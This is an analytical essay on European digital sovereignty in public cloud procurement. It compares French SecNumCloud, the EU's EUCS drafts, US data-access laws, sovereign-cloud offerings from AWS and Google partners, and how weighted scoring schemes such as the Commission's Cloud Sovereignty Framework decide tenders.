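Many Europeans doubt that contracts and technical checks can make a foreign supplier safe, because it has to obey its own government. They want public buyers to favor European-owned suppliers, which they argue would keep sensitive services out of foreign governments' reach and give European companies enough customers to grow.

### Who wants a preference

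The French government is the most prominent supporter. According to Heise, Macron complained at the Berlin summit in November 2025 that anyone may compete in Europe, but the EU alone does not favor its own companies. Some members of the European Parliament largely agree. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they want the EU's planned cloud law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry compete. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), several EU stakeholders support the law, while most of those who consider it discriminatory come from outside the EU.

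Many of the companies making this case would profit from a preference. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators, wants public demand to create "real market opportunities for European providers", and several operators sell cloud services. The EuroStack campaign and its French ally CNLL represent European software and cloud companies. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the French provider Cloud Temple argued that some infrastructure must stay under European control. All of Cloud Temple's products have, or are meant to get, the French security label that requires such control, so a wider requirement would remove some of its competitors. American suppliers would gain just as much from an open market.

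### Why ownership might matter

A company's managers answer to its owners, who must obey the law of the country where they are based. If a Seattle company owns a Munich cloud provider, the US government can reach the provider by giving orders to its parent. EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, says the Patriot Act, the CLOUD Act and FISA make it easier for the US government to get data from such providers. A contract can't remove this risk, as Anthropic's customers found in June. A European owner would also be subject to government orders, but they would come from a European government.

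This reasoning treats the EU as a single country. A Polish ministry that rents servers from a French company depends on decisions made in Paris, where Polish voters have no say. Supporters can answer that EU law and the EU's courts limit what France may do to Polish customers, while the ministry has no comparable protection against the US government. That answer is good for most purposes but weaker for national security, which the EU treaty leaves to each state.

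The economic argument is about scale. A cloud provider has to build data centers and write a great deal of software before it earns much, and each additional customer then costs it relatively little. Large providers can therefore offer more for the same price, which brings them more customers. According to EUISS, European companies' share of the European market for cloud infrastructure fell from 22 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2024, even though their revenues grew. The three largest American providers had nearly two-thirds of the market. A six-year government contract would give a smaller company a predictable income, which it could borrow against to build.

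The Bundesbank (2026) published a paper in July that uses Airbus as the model, a Franco-German consortium founded when Europe had fallen behind in aviation. The paper puts the global IT market at $5.6 trillion, so even a small gain in market share would be worth a lot. But Airbus needed decades and a lot of public money. It also grew by selling to airlines around the world that European governments could not order to buy its aircraft, so its history supports long-term investment more than a rule favoring European suppliers.

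Macron exaggerates when he claims that only the EU doesn't favor its own companies. China has spent years replacing foreign technology in its government offices, and the United States has had a Buy American Act since 1933. But the United States waives that law for many suppliers from countries it has procurement agreements with, and its approval system for cloud services is open to foreign companies.

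The legal and economic arguments support different rules. If the danger is a foreign order, a strict ownership requirement makes sense for a police database but hardly for a library's events calendar. If the aim is to help European companies grow, the calendar matters too, because suppliers need many customers. A modest advantage across all public purchasing might then do more than a ban on foreign suppliers in a few sensitive areas. The Commission seems interested in the broader approach. CISERO's *European Commission Proposes Strategic Overhaul of Public Procurement* reports that the Commission's proposed Public Procurement Regulation would strengthen the preference for European suppliers.

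### SecNumCloud, the French model

France has already turned the legal argument into a detailed standard, SecNumCloud, a qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives to individual cloud services. The current requirements, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), cover ordinary security as well as protection from non-European law. A provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU, and must store and process customers' data there.

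A shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent. For example, an American fund could own 20 percent of an unlisted provider and a Japanese bank another 19 percent, but the provider would break the rule if a Canadian investor then bought 5 percent. In a listed company, only stakes large enough to require public declaration count toward these limits. Non-EU shareholders also may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.

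These limits would achieve little if a French provider passed the work on to an American one. ANSSI therefore requires that a foreign or foreign-controlled subcontractor have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, or data about them, such as access logs. The provider must also be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. This second requirement addresses a cut-off like the one in June, which restricting access to data would not.

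A qualification lasts three years. ANSSI (2025) certified that one qualified service protects against non-European law and satisfies a recommendation in the French state's cloud doctrine. An official who buys the service doesn't have to investigate the provider's shareholders.

American companies adapted to the rules instead of leaving the market. Microsoft and Google partnered with French companies, which led to Bleu and S3NS, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EU relaxes cloud contract bidding rules for hyperscalers*. EUISS observes that France and other supporters of strict criteria now recognize that ownership rules do not curb American dominance, because services like these also capture the part of the market reserved for sovereign providers. A rule written to protect data can succeed and still do little for European software companies.

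### The fight over the EU certification scheme

France wanted similar rules for the whole EU. In 2019 the Commission had asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design a common certificate for cloud services, known as EUCS. Eckhardt and Hoffmann (2025) compare its drafts in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*. The December 2020 draft required providers only to disclose where they kept data and which law applied. By May 2023 ENISA had added a top level for the most sensitive services. Providers at that level would have needed their global headquarters in the EU, and no company from outside the EU could have controlled them. They would also have had to refuse any request from investigators not based on European law.

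The certificate was to be voluntary, but a separate EU directive lets governments require hospitals, energy companies and other essential organisations to use certified services. Foreign suppliers could therefore have lost these organisations as customers.

Seven governments, including those of the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and Sweden, objected in July 2022 that the ownership rules brought politics into a technical scheme. After the 2023 draft, the Dutch led a group of twelve. EUISS traces many of these positions to industrial ties. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with large American providers, while French companies had invested heavily in meeting the SecNumCloud requirements. As customers, European banks, clearing houses and insurers had no competitor to shut out, and they also criticized the rules, according to VnExpress' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity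 certification scheme, document shows*.

This was only partly a dispute between France and Germany. EUISS lists Germany, Italy and Spain among the early supporters of the ownership clause, though by September 2022 the German government was calling for a political discussion of the scheme. France and Germany differed more clearly in their national standards. Germany's C5 catalogue sets minimum requirements for secure cloud computing but does not cap foreign ownership. According to Le Monde Informatique, the two governments had no common view of digital sovereignty before June 2026.

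ENISA removed the ownership rules in March 2024 and returned to disclosure requirements. France then asked the Council's lawyers to check the change, as Agence Europe's *France appeals to Legal Service of Council of EU* reports. France had a particular reason to fight it, because a weak EUCS could have ended France's SecNumCloud scheme. When the EU adopts a certification scheme, national schemes covering the same services normally lapse, and governments can keep a conflicting one only in exceptional cases, for reasons of national cybersecurity.

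National experts were due to approve EUCS on 18 June 2024, but the item was removed from their agenda the weekend before. According to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again*, the Commission had not yet explained whether countries could add their own sovereignty criteria.

*Cloud sovrano, la nuova strategia Ue* (Balocco, 2026) reports that EUCS was still in development at ENISA in August 2026. In January, the Commission had proposed limiting EU certification schemes to technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). If lawmakers agree, ownership rules will not return to EUCS. The Commission instead put its sovereignty criteria into a framework in the Cloud and AI Development Act. Eurosmart (2026), a cybersecurity industry association, describes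 that framework as complementing the EUCS certificate.

### What France got into the joint paper, and what it gave up

According to Fermigier, the joint paper's headquarters criterion uses exactly the wording that CNLL, EuroStack and their European ally APELL had campaigned for. They also got indicators that reward European suppliers, research and jobs, and the aim of having critical infrastructure rely primarily on solutions from EU countries. Both gains support the economic argument, which SecNumCloud hardly addresses.

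On ownership, though, France signed something much looser than its own standard.

| | SecNumCloud (2022) | EUCS draft of May 2023, top level | Joint paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | In the EU | In the EU, including the global headquarters | Top holding company in the EU or, under conditions, in a trusted partner state |
| Non-EU ownership | Up to 24% for one shareholder and 39% for all | No effective control | Disclosure of ownership shares |
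| Customers' data | Stored and processed in the EU | Stored and processed in the EU, with narrow exceptions | Commission to set standards for the most sensitive data |
| If a provider falls short | No qualification | No top-level certificate | Other strengths may compensate |

France also accepted that trade agreements take precedence over the headquarters criterion and that the criteria are not binding. It gave up little at home with these concessions, because a non-binding paper leaves SecNumCloud in place.

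Fermigier is more troubled by the joint paper's timing. The Commission had presented its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June, two weeks earlier. He counts three significant retreats between a draft that circulated in late May and the final proposals, and blames them on American lobbying and diplomacy. He argues that an earlier joint position could have influenced those decisions. He may be right, but the two governments can still seek changes in the EU negotiations.

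### Prices, quality and protected companies

If public buyers exclude some bidders, the remaining ones have less reason to keep prices down. BSA, a software industry association with many American members, also objected to the SecNumCloud ownership rules when France was drafting them. It warned that the rules could considerably raise compliance costs without improving security, because how a provider protects data matters more than where it stores the data. Supporters of a preference reply that a low bid leaves out the cost of depending on the bidder. A city that accepts a cheap first contract may have to pay more at renewal if it can't leave the supplier. This is a strong argument for requiring exit plans, whoever owns the supplier.

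Recent purchases show that public buyers can find European suppliers. In April 2026, the Commission awarded four sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026). The contracts went to Germany's StackIT, France's Scaleway and groups led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom and Belgium's Proximus. The Dutch government has a framework agreement with StackIT, and Denmark's state railway and Germany's public broadcasters have included sovereignty requirements in their purchases.

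None of these reports compares the prices with what an American provider would have charged, so we can't tell from them whether a preference costs more. The Commission's contracts are also too small to change the European market, at most €30 million a year between four suppliers. And if Wildberger is right about the two large German cloud contracts, good European suppliers can sometimes win without a preference.

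Some governments worry more about quality than price. The Baltic and eastern European states face regular Russian cyberattacks, and EUISS explains that they want the best protection available now, which often comes from American companies. Macron's proposal partly allows for this, since he wants buyers to choose European products where they exist. SecNumCloud tests security as well as ownership. Providers must undergo a qualified audit every year, and auditors try to break into their systems. A service that passes should be reasonably secure, but it may still lack functions that ministry programmers are used to.

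Some supporters of a European preference also object that it could protect established companies. CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, warned in July that most independent providers can't meet the sovereignty conditions in the Commission's proposed cloud law, so the law would increase dependence on American technology (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). A forty-person hosting company in Lille may be entirely European and still fail to meet the paperwork requirements, while a large telecom company can pay for audits and lawyers and license software from Google.

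Fermigier's proposal to split public contracts would help because small software publishers could then bid without a large partner. A time limit like the one the Dutch government wants would also help, since a supplier that knows its advantage will end in five years has a reason to improve before then.

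## Does a provider's home country decide who controls a service?

Supporters of openness and supporters of European ownership disagree on the factual question of whether encryption, contracts and separate operations can keep a foreign government out of a European service. The answer depends on whether that government wants to read a customer's data, cut off the customer's service, or stop the updates and spare parts that keep a system working. A protection against one of these actions can be useless against another.

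### Reading data

ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains that the CLOUD Act of March 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. The legal test is whether the company has "possession, custody, or control" of the data. If a German subsidiary keeps files in Frankfurt and its American parent can access them, a US court can order the parent to produce them.

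The law limits searches. On 13 May 2026 Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that a judge must first find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a specific serious crime (Assemblée nationale transcript, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She added that under a similar rule the EU adopted in 2023, an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

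A separate power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers. A special court approves the general procedures every year, but no judge examines each target, and the orders are secret. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the inquiry that American law prevents Google from giving details, so its transparency report contains only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

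The best-known testimony on these laws came on 10 June 2025, when Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, spoke under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without explicit French authorization. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to *Legal Director confirmed*, a report on the German news site it-daily.

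Carniaux was describing a legal duty, but he said that such requests had not affected any European company in recent years, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. His colleague Pierre Lagarde added that, since January 2025, Microsoft has guaranteed by contract that European customers' data stays in the EU. That guarantee offers little protection against the CLOUD Act, which applies to data a provider controls, wherever it is stored.

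In May 2026 members of the Assemblée nationale asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the narrower question of whether they would have to hand over French data once an American judge had upheld the demand. De Bilbao didn't answer yes or no, but said Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration and had one case involving a private company in the past three years. That case seems inconsistent with Carniaux's answer, unless it came after his testimony or the company was not European. Arnaud David of AWS said his company had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Only Geraud de Lescazes of Google said plainly that his company cooperates when a judge asks, whether the judge is French or American. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, took the other two companies' answers to mean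 yes.

American authorities can therefore obtain the data under American law, although the companies report that this rarely happens. Outsiders can't check the companies' figures for secret intelligence orders.

Encryption helps a great deal if the customer holds the key. Cloud providers usually encrypt everything they store, but if they also manage the keys, they may be able to decrypt a file when a court orders them to. If a hospital keeps the only key itself, the provider can hand over only encrypted files. But if the hospital loses that key, it can no longer read its records.

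This works well for archives and backups. It is harder for services that must process the data, such as searching a mailbox, because ordinary software can't work on encrypted data. Microsoft offers "confidential computing", in which a protected part of the processor decrypts the data. The system releases the key only after checking that the expected software version is running. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, said that nobody at Microsoft can see the data. AWS makes a similar claim for Nitro, the security system in its servers. Customers still have to trust the designers of the chips and software, who are mostly American.

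It is also unclear how many customers use the strongest option. Limantour said that holding one's own key is free and that Microsoft recommends it, but he didn't know what share of customers do. AWS manages the keys itself by default, and it also had no figure for customers who run their own key vaults.

### Cutting off a service

The most disputed case concerns Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump sanctioned him on 6 February 2025. *Life under sanctions* recounts that in May the news agency AP reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court.

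Smith's denial and AP's report can both be true, since Smith spoke of services to the court and AP wrote about one person's account. According to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC had decided to end Khan's access. One MP replied that Microsoft itself had cut Khan off because of the sanctions. In May de Bilbao said only that Microsoft had not cut off the ICC. It remains unclear who switched off the account, though nobody seems to dispute that the sanctions were the reason.

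Google's testimony is easier to interpret. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed under oath that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC who is also under US sanctions, could not open a Gmail account, even as a private individual. The sanctions apply to Guillou himself, so it makes no difference where Google would store his messages.

Suppliers can also cut off customers for reasons of their own. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in the press. A French or German supplier could make a similar decision, so this risk has little to do with the supplier's nationality.

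The US order on Anthropic's models was much broader than the ICC sanctions because it covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown notes that it also required a license for transfers within a foreign country. If a German reseller had offered Fable 5 to German customers from servers in Frankfurt, those transfers would have needed a license. Neither the data center's location nor the reseller's German ownership would have restored access, because Anthropic controlled the model and had to obey the order.

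De Bilbao called the probability of a general cut-off extremely low or even nonexistent. Microsoft has invested so much in Europe, she said, that such a step would be suicidal. She is probably right that Microsoft doesn't want to cut off its customers, but Anthropic cut off its own customers without wanting to.

The damage in June was limited partly because European administrations had not yet built the leading American models deeply into their work (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). Cloud services are already built deeply into that work, so a comparable order against a large cloud provider would do far more harm. That also makes it a more drastic step for Washington to take against allies.

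### An American cloud run from Germany

Amazon responded to these worries with the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg on 15 January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as physically and logically separate from the company's other clouds. Wildberger and Bär, the German ministers who later presented the joint paper and attended the Center's signing, both praised the new cloud in the launch statement.

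Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion of its own money in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Germany through 2040, or roughly half a billion euros a year, according to its announcement *AWS plans to invest €7.8 billion into the AWS European Sovereign Cloud*. Le Monde Informatique presented the figure as part of an agreement between Germany and AWS, but Amazon's announcements mention no purchase or contribution by the German state. The confusion may come from a cooperation agreement that AWS did sign with the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, on the technical requirements for separate operation.

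AWS set up a new parent company and three subsidiaries in Germany for the service. The subsidiaries own the infrastructure and employ EU residents to run it. Both managing directors and all five advisory board members are EU citizens, and three of the board members work for Amazon.

These arrangements determine who runs the cloud day to day, but Amazon still owns it. Abilian's *Amazon Web Services* notes that the German companies belong entirely to Amazon and concludes that US courts could compel the American parent to produce data. Abilian, Fermigier's software company, wants public buyers to choose European suppliers, but the point about ownership doesn't depend on that view. Under German law, the owner of a limited company can normally replace its managers and give them binding instructions, though not to break the law.

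AWS says the cloud could run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorised employees in the EU would have access to a copy of the source code. Julien Lépine of AWS told the French inquiry that the European engineers can install and maintain this code over the long term. Customers also get twelve months' notice before AWS ends a service.

This design should work well if somebody cuts an undersea cable. An order from the US government would be harder to handle, because the staff in Brandenburg could technically keep the service running, but Amazon, their owner, might be legally required to stop them. The managers would have to choose between Amazon's instruction and their obligations in Europe, and courts in two countries might disagree about which took priority.

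The Dutch government hired the law firm Greenberg Traurig to examine such questions. The government summarised the study in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), writing that US access to customers' data, or a suspension of services because of US sanctions, is unlikely but "zeker niet ondenkbaar" (certainly not unthinkable). The government concludes that the cloud does not offer full sovereignty. The study was purely legal and did not examine AWS's technical or organisational measures, according to CIO Platform's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026).

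In Paris, David cited this study as evidence that an interruption was unlikely. He conceded that he could not rule one out, but he didn't mention the conclusion about sovereignty.

Security agencies disagree as well. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, said in the launch statement that the future of the largest American cloud companies in Europe lies in services like this one. The BSI contributed to the design and promised to monitor how AWS implements it, so Plattner was endorsing a plan rather than reporting audit results. The French government had already said, in an answer to the Assemblée nationale, that earlier remarks by the BSI's president did not commit France and that AWS would have to meet the SecNumCloud criteria there. A company wholly owned by Amazon can't meet them, because SecNumCloud limits foreign ownership.

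### Stopping updates and spare parts

A foreign government could also leave a service running but forbid the supplier to maintain it. Cloud software needs constant repairs. Chatelain cited an estimate by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI that someone finds and exploits a flaw in five days on average, while other experts had told her 24 hours. But Limantour said that systems without updates don't stop overnight and that the risks would take several half-years to become serious.

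These estimates measure different things. An attacker may try to exploit a new flaw within days, but a well-defended system has other barriers. Limantour's estimate seems plausible for a carefully isolated system, but optimistic for an ordinary office whose servers are open to the internet.

S3NS, the French cloud that uses Google's technology, shows how a European operator can reduce this dependence. Google puts each update on a quarantine server and has no access beyond it. Thales, which controls S3NS, then decides whether and when to install the update. Thales can see the source code and has promised to keep the service running for twelve months if there is a problem with updates. A year is enough to move many customers elsewhere, but probably not to replace Google's software. Even with Google's help, S3NS needed five years to get about thirty services ready and qualified.

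Google has also promised its direct customers access to its code if it has to interrupt their service. Geraud de Lescazes admitted that this would not be simple and that customers would need engineers who could use the code. A town hall almost certainly has no such engineers, though a large bank might.

Hardware is a harder problem because chip factories can't be copied. The Biden administration's AI rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped, would have controlled exports of advanced chips, on less favorable terms for much of eastern Europe than for the west. A Polish cloud company would have faced tighter limits than a French one, and having European owners would not have changed that.

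### European owners and foreign components

SKEMA Publika (2026), the think tank of a French business school, observes that European services often rely on non-EU companies such as Microsoft and Google for operating systems, tools for checking users' identities and virtualisation software, which divides one physical server among several customers. An organisation can therefore keep its data in Europe without controlling the updates or inner workings of the systems that handle it. SKEMA Publika calls this dependence insidious because users don't see it in the applications they use.

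This exposure is smaller than what customers of an American cloud face. If a provider in Lyon runs American software on its own servers, the software's maker normally has no copy of the customers' files to hand over. An export ban might end updates, and some programs would stop when their licenses expired, but chips already installed would keep working. The provider might have months or years to adapt, while Anthropic's customers had hours.

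European companies can also come under US jurisdiction through their business in the United States, as OVHcloud's position on the CLOUD Act shows. Their owners can change too. In April 2026 the American company Kyndryl was taking over Solvinity, a Dutch company that runs DigiD, the digital identity system most people in the Netherlands use to access tax and health services. A senior privacy adviser at the government's digital services agency warned that the deal would bring information about everyone in the country within reach of US authorities, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Parliament asked the government to end Solvinity's contract if the takeover went ahead.

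A ministry that checks where a provider is headquartered only when it signs the contract would miss such a case. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch government's agreement with the German provider StackIT covers termination if the provider comes under the control of a party outside the European Economic Area.

### Software on the customer's own machines

An open-weight model can't disappear the way Fable 5 did. Once a ministry has downloaded the files, it can run the model on its own computers without contacting the developer, so the developer can't shut it off. The US government could forbid an American developer to publish the next version or to help the ministry with the current one. It could even try to outlaw further use of the files, but it could not remotely delete the ministry's copy.

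The ministry still needs servers to run its copy of the model. If it rents them from an American cloud company, an order against that company would stop the model along with everything else the ministry runs there. If it uses its own servers, it will eventually need new chips. The downloaded copy also won't improve as other models do. Shamir considers the open alternatives only months behind the best American models and good enough for most current uses, except some cyberdefence work. The lag may matter there because a ministry needs to find flaws in its software before attackers do.

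Some commercial cloud software can work in a similar way. Google sells a fully disconnected version of its cloud. Geraud de Lescazes said nobody can disconnect it because it has no connection. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Local, runs in the customer's own data center. Limantour told the French inquiry that it can be entirely disconnected, but Milward had told British members of parliament that it can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". A buyer who wants protection against a cut-off would need to know how long that period is and what happens to the license afterwards.

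### Which protection works against which power

A provider's home country matters most when customers depend on a live service that the provider can switch off, and less for encrypted archives or software that customers run themselves. European ownership is the broadest protection against foreign demands for data and sudden cut-offs, but it does much less to secure the supply of updates and chips.

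| Protection | Against reading data | Against a cut-off | Against a stop to updates and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider's data center in Europe | Very little | None | None |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Strong for stored files, weaker for data in use | None | None |
| American-owned cloud run separately in Europe | Partial, since the parent remains under US law | Good for technical failures, uncertain against a US order | A copy of the code helps if local engineers can maintain it |
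| European-controlled cloud with American software | Strong | Strong in the short term | About a year in the case of S3NS |
| European-owned cloud with mostly European or open-source software | Strong, unless the company is also under US jurisdiction | Strong | Good for software, weak for chips |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Strong | Strong | The model keeps working but falls behind |

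## Can a service be scored against the six dimensions?

In the joint paper, published in English by BMDS, France and Germany wrote that they were trying to make digital sovereignty "as operational as possible". A fair test is whether an official could use the six dimensions to choose between two bids.

### Two invented cloud services

The joint paper has no scoring scale, so this example uses one from 0 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). The two services and their scores are invented. Service X belongs to an American company, which runs it in Europe on separate machines with European staff. Service Y belongs to a small European company.

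| Dimension | X | Y | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Enforcement | 1 | 4 | X complies with EU law but has an American parent. Y's owners are European. |
| 3.2 Technological capability | 4 | 2 | X has thousands of engineers, Y has thirty. |
| 3.3 Economic value | 2 | 4 | X does its core development in America, Y in the EU. |
| 3.4 Data protection | 3 | 3 | Both let customers hold their own keys. |
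| 3.5 Substitutability | 3 | 3 | Both have open interfaces and a written exit plan. |
| 3.6 Infrastructure resilience | 4 | 1 | X has several data centers far apart, Y has one. |
| Total | 17 | 17 | |

The official can't apply most of the criteria in 3.2 to a cloud service, because they describe an economy rather than a product. The official has to replace them with a question about the service itself. In the example, the question is how well the provider's engineers can develop and repair the service, and X scores a 4.

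Another official might ask how well engineers in Europe could do this without help from the American parent, which is arguably closer to what the two governments meant. X might then score only 2. Its total would drop to 15 and its average from 2.83 to 2.50, so Y would win before any weights were applied.

### How the weights pick the winner

With the original scores and equal weights, X and Y tie. The table shows the result when one dimension counts for 40 percent and the other five for 12 percent each. The 16 and the 13 are the sums of each service's scores on the other five dimensions.

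| Weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17 ÷ 6 = 2.83 | 17 ÷ 6 = 2.83 |
| 40% on enforcement | 0.40 × 1 + 0.12 × 16 = 2.32 | 0.40 × 4 + 0.12 × 13 = 3.16 |
| 40% on infrastructure | 0.40 × 4 + 0.12 × 13 = 3.16 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.12 × 16 = 2.32 |

A justice ministry that stores witness statements could reasonably give the 40 percent weight to enforcement, and an agency that sends out flood warnings could give it to infrastructure. The joint paper allows both choices, but it also allows an official who already wants X or Y to choose weights that favor it.

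More generally, if each of two services is better than the other in at least one dimension, some weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead. Weights stop mattering only if one service is at least as good as the other in every dimension, and then the official hardly needs a score. A small change in weights also breaks the tie between X and Y. If enforcement counts for 17 percent instead of a sixth, and the other five dimensions share the rest equally, Y is ahead.

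The weights were disputed before the joint paper came out. In May 2026 BMDS asked associations how relevant they found parts of the planned framework. The Open Source Business Alliance (OSBA), which represents German open-source companies, replied in *Antwort auf den Fragebogen der deutsch-französischen Taskforce für die Digitale Souveränität Europas* (2026). Of the ministry's dimensions, it rated technological capability and substitutability much higher than the rest and economic value much lower, because it thinks open-source software does more for sovereignty than a superficial "Buy European" policy.

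OSBA gave no percentages. If the two dimensions it favors count for 30 percent each, economic value for 4 percent and the other three dimensions for 12 percent each, X gets 3.14 and Y gets 2.62. OSBA would probably dislike this result, since it strongly criticizes treating the big proprietary cloud companies from outside Europe as trustworthy. It could object that X doesn't deserve a 4 for technological capability if customers can't inspect or change its code. So even people who agree on the weights may still disagree about the scores.

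### Compensation or minimum scores

An average lets a strength make up for a weakness even when the strength doesn't protect against the danger in question. If an order from Washington stops X, having data centers far apart won't restart it, and European ownership won't bring Y back if its only data center floods.

The usual remedy is to set a minimum score for every dimension. If the minimum is 2, X fails on enforcement and Y fails on infrastructure, however the dimensions are weighted. The official then has no eligible supplier, and the office would probably keep its current one, which might score worse than both X and Y.

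A buyer can also set minimums for only some dimensions. A minimum of 2 on enforcement alone excludes X, so Y wins, while the same minimum on infrastructure alone excludes Y. Lowering the minimum to 1 on every dimension admits both again, and the weights decide. The political choice therefore remains, but minimums make it easier to see.

The minimums also affect the two companies differently. Y can meet an infrastructure minimum by paying to build or rent a second data center. X can't meet an enforcement minimum through investment, because its parent company is American. It would have to sell the service to a European owner or license its technology to one, as Google does with S3NS. Setting an enforcement minimum is therefore close to deciding who may bid at all, which supporters of openness and supporters of European ownership disagree about.

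### The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

Eight months before the joint paper, the European Commission published *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which has eight objectives and includes weights and a system of minimums. The Commission wrote it for a tender to buy cloud services for the EU's own institutions.

| Objective | Some of what the buyer examines | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Where decisions are made, financing, protection against takeovers | 15% |
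| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act | 10% |
| Data and AI | Who controls the encryption keys, where processing happens | 10% |
| Operational | Whether Europeans can run the service without foreign help | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of the hardware and software | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards, open licenses, documentation | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Certificates, control of security monitoring, patches | 10% |
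| Environmental sustainability | Energy use, treatment of old hardware | 5% |

The buyer gives each bid an assurance level, called a SEAL, for every objective. At SEAL-0, companies from outside the EU control the service exclusively, under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but outsiders keep indirect control and the service has material foreign dependencies. At SEAL-3, outsiders have only marginal control. SEAL-4 requires complete EU control and no critical dependency on anyone outside the EU.

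The tender documents set a minimum level for each objective, and the buyer rejects any bid that falls short on even one. The buyer uses the weights only to compare the remaining bids. For each objective, the buyer divides the points a bid earned by the maximum possible and multiplies the result by the weight. A bid with half the points for supply chain gets 10 of the 20 available. The sum across objectives is the bid's sovereignty score, which counts toward its quality mark.

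In *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, the Commission adds that a service's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. Under the same rule, X and Y would both rate 1 overall, although each averages 2.83.

PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* reports that the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand called the framework "beyond parody" because supply chain carries twice the weight of legal independence. On score alone, an American company could therefore beat a European one, since a bidder with no points for legal independence could still reach 90 out of 100. But legal independence also has a minimum level, which should exclude such a bidder before scoring. The European Commission said it gave legal independence a low weight because the tender already contained safeguards on legal matters and security.

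### What happened in the tender

The Commission required SEAL-2 and asked bidders 43 questions. Nine were only about the companies and their subcontractors, for example who owned them. Another 19 had to be answered for every technical layer, including storage and networks, so a provider with a European owner could not hide a foreign component in one of those layers.

*Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) shows that the four winners did not all reach the same level. StackIT, Scaleway and the group led by Post Telecom, which includes OVHcloud, reached SEAL-3. The group led by Proximus reached only SEAL-2 because it relies on S3NS, which uses Google's technology. The Stack's *Digital sovereignty is all the rage in Europe* notes that none reached SEAL-4.

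The outcome depended heavily on where the European Commission set the minimum. With the same bids, it would have rejected Proximus if the minimum had been SEAL-3, and all four winners if it had been SEAL-4. The Commission presents the Proximus award as proof that non-European technology can meet the minimum if European companies operate it under strict rules, but a critic could equally take it as proof that the minimum was too low. According to the Commission's guidance, a SEAL-2 service would keep running after a break with the maker of its underlying technology but would lose updates and security patches.

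S3NS didn't even need the offsetting that Fermigier fears under the joint paper, because the Commission's minimum allowed for its dependence on Google.

European companies led all four winning groups, which weakens the warning in CISPE's *No Such Thing as "75% Sovereign"* (2025) that most European providers would probably score lower than the American giants. But the Commission's announcement contains no scores and doesn't name the losing bidders, so it doesn't show whether an American company bid or how one would have scored.

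The Commission says in the guidance that SEAL-4 is out of reach for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware, and that an easier top level would separate providers better. It also says that checking what bidders had declared about themselves took officials a lot of work. A Commission department that buys cloud services for all the EU institutions can manage that work, but a district council probably can't.

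### The case for flexible criteria

Flexible criteria make sense because buyers face different risks. The justice ministry, which holds witness statements, is mostly worried about a foreign demand for its files, while the flood agency is mostly worried about a failure during a storm. If both had to use the same weights, at least one would be buying protection against the wrong risk. A single strict standard would also be expensive for the many public tasks in which a day's outage or a leaked file does little harm.

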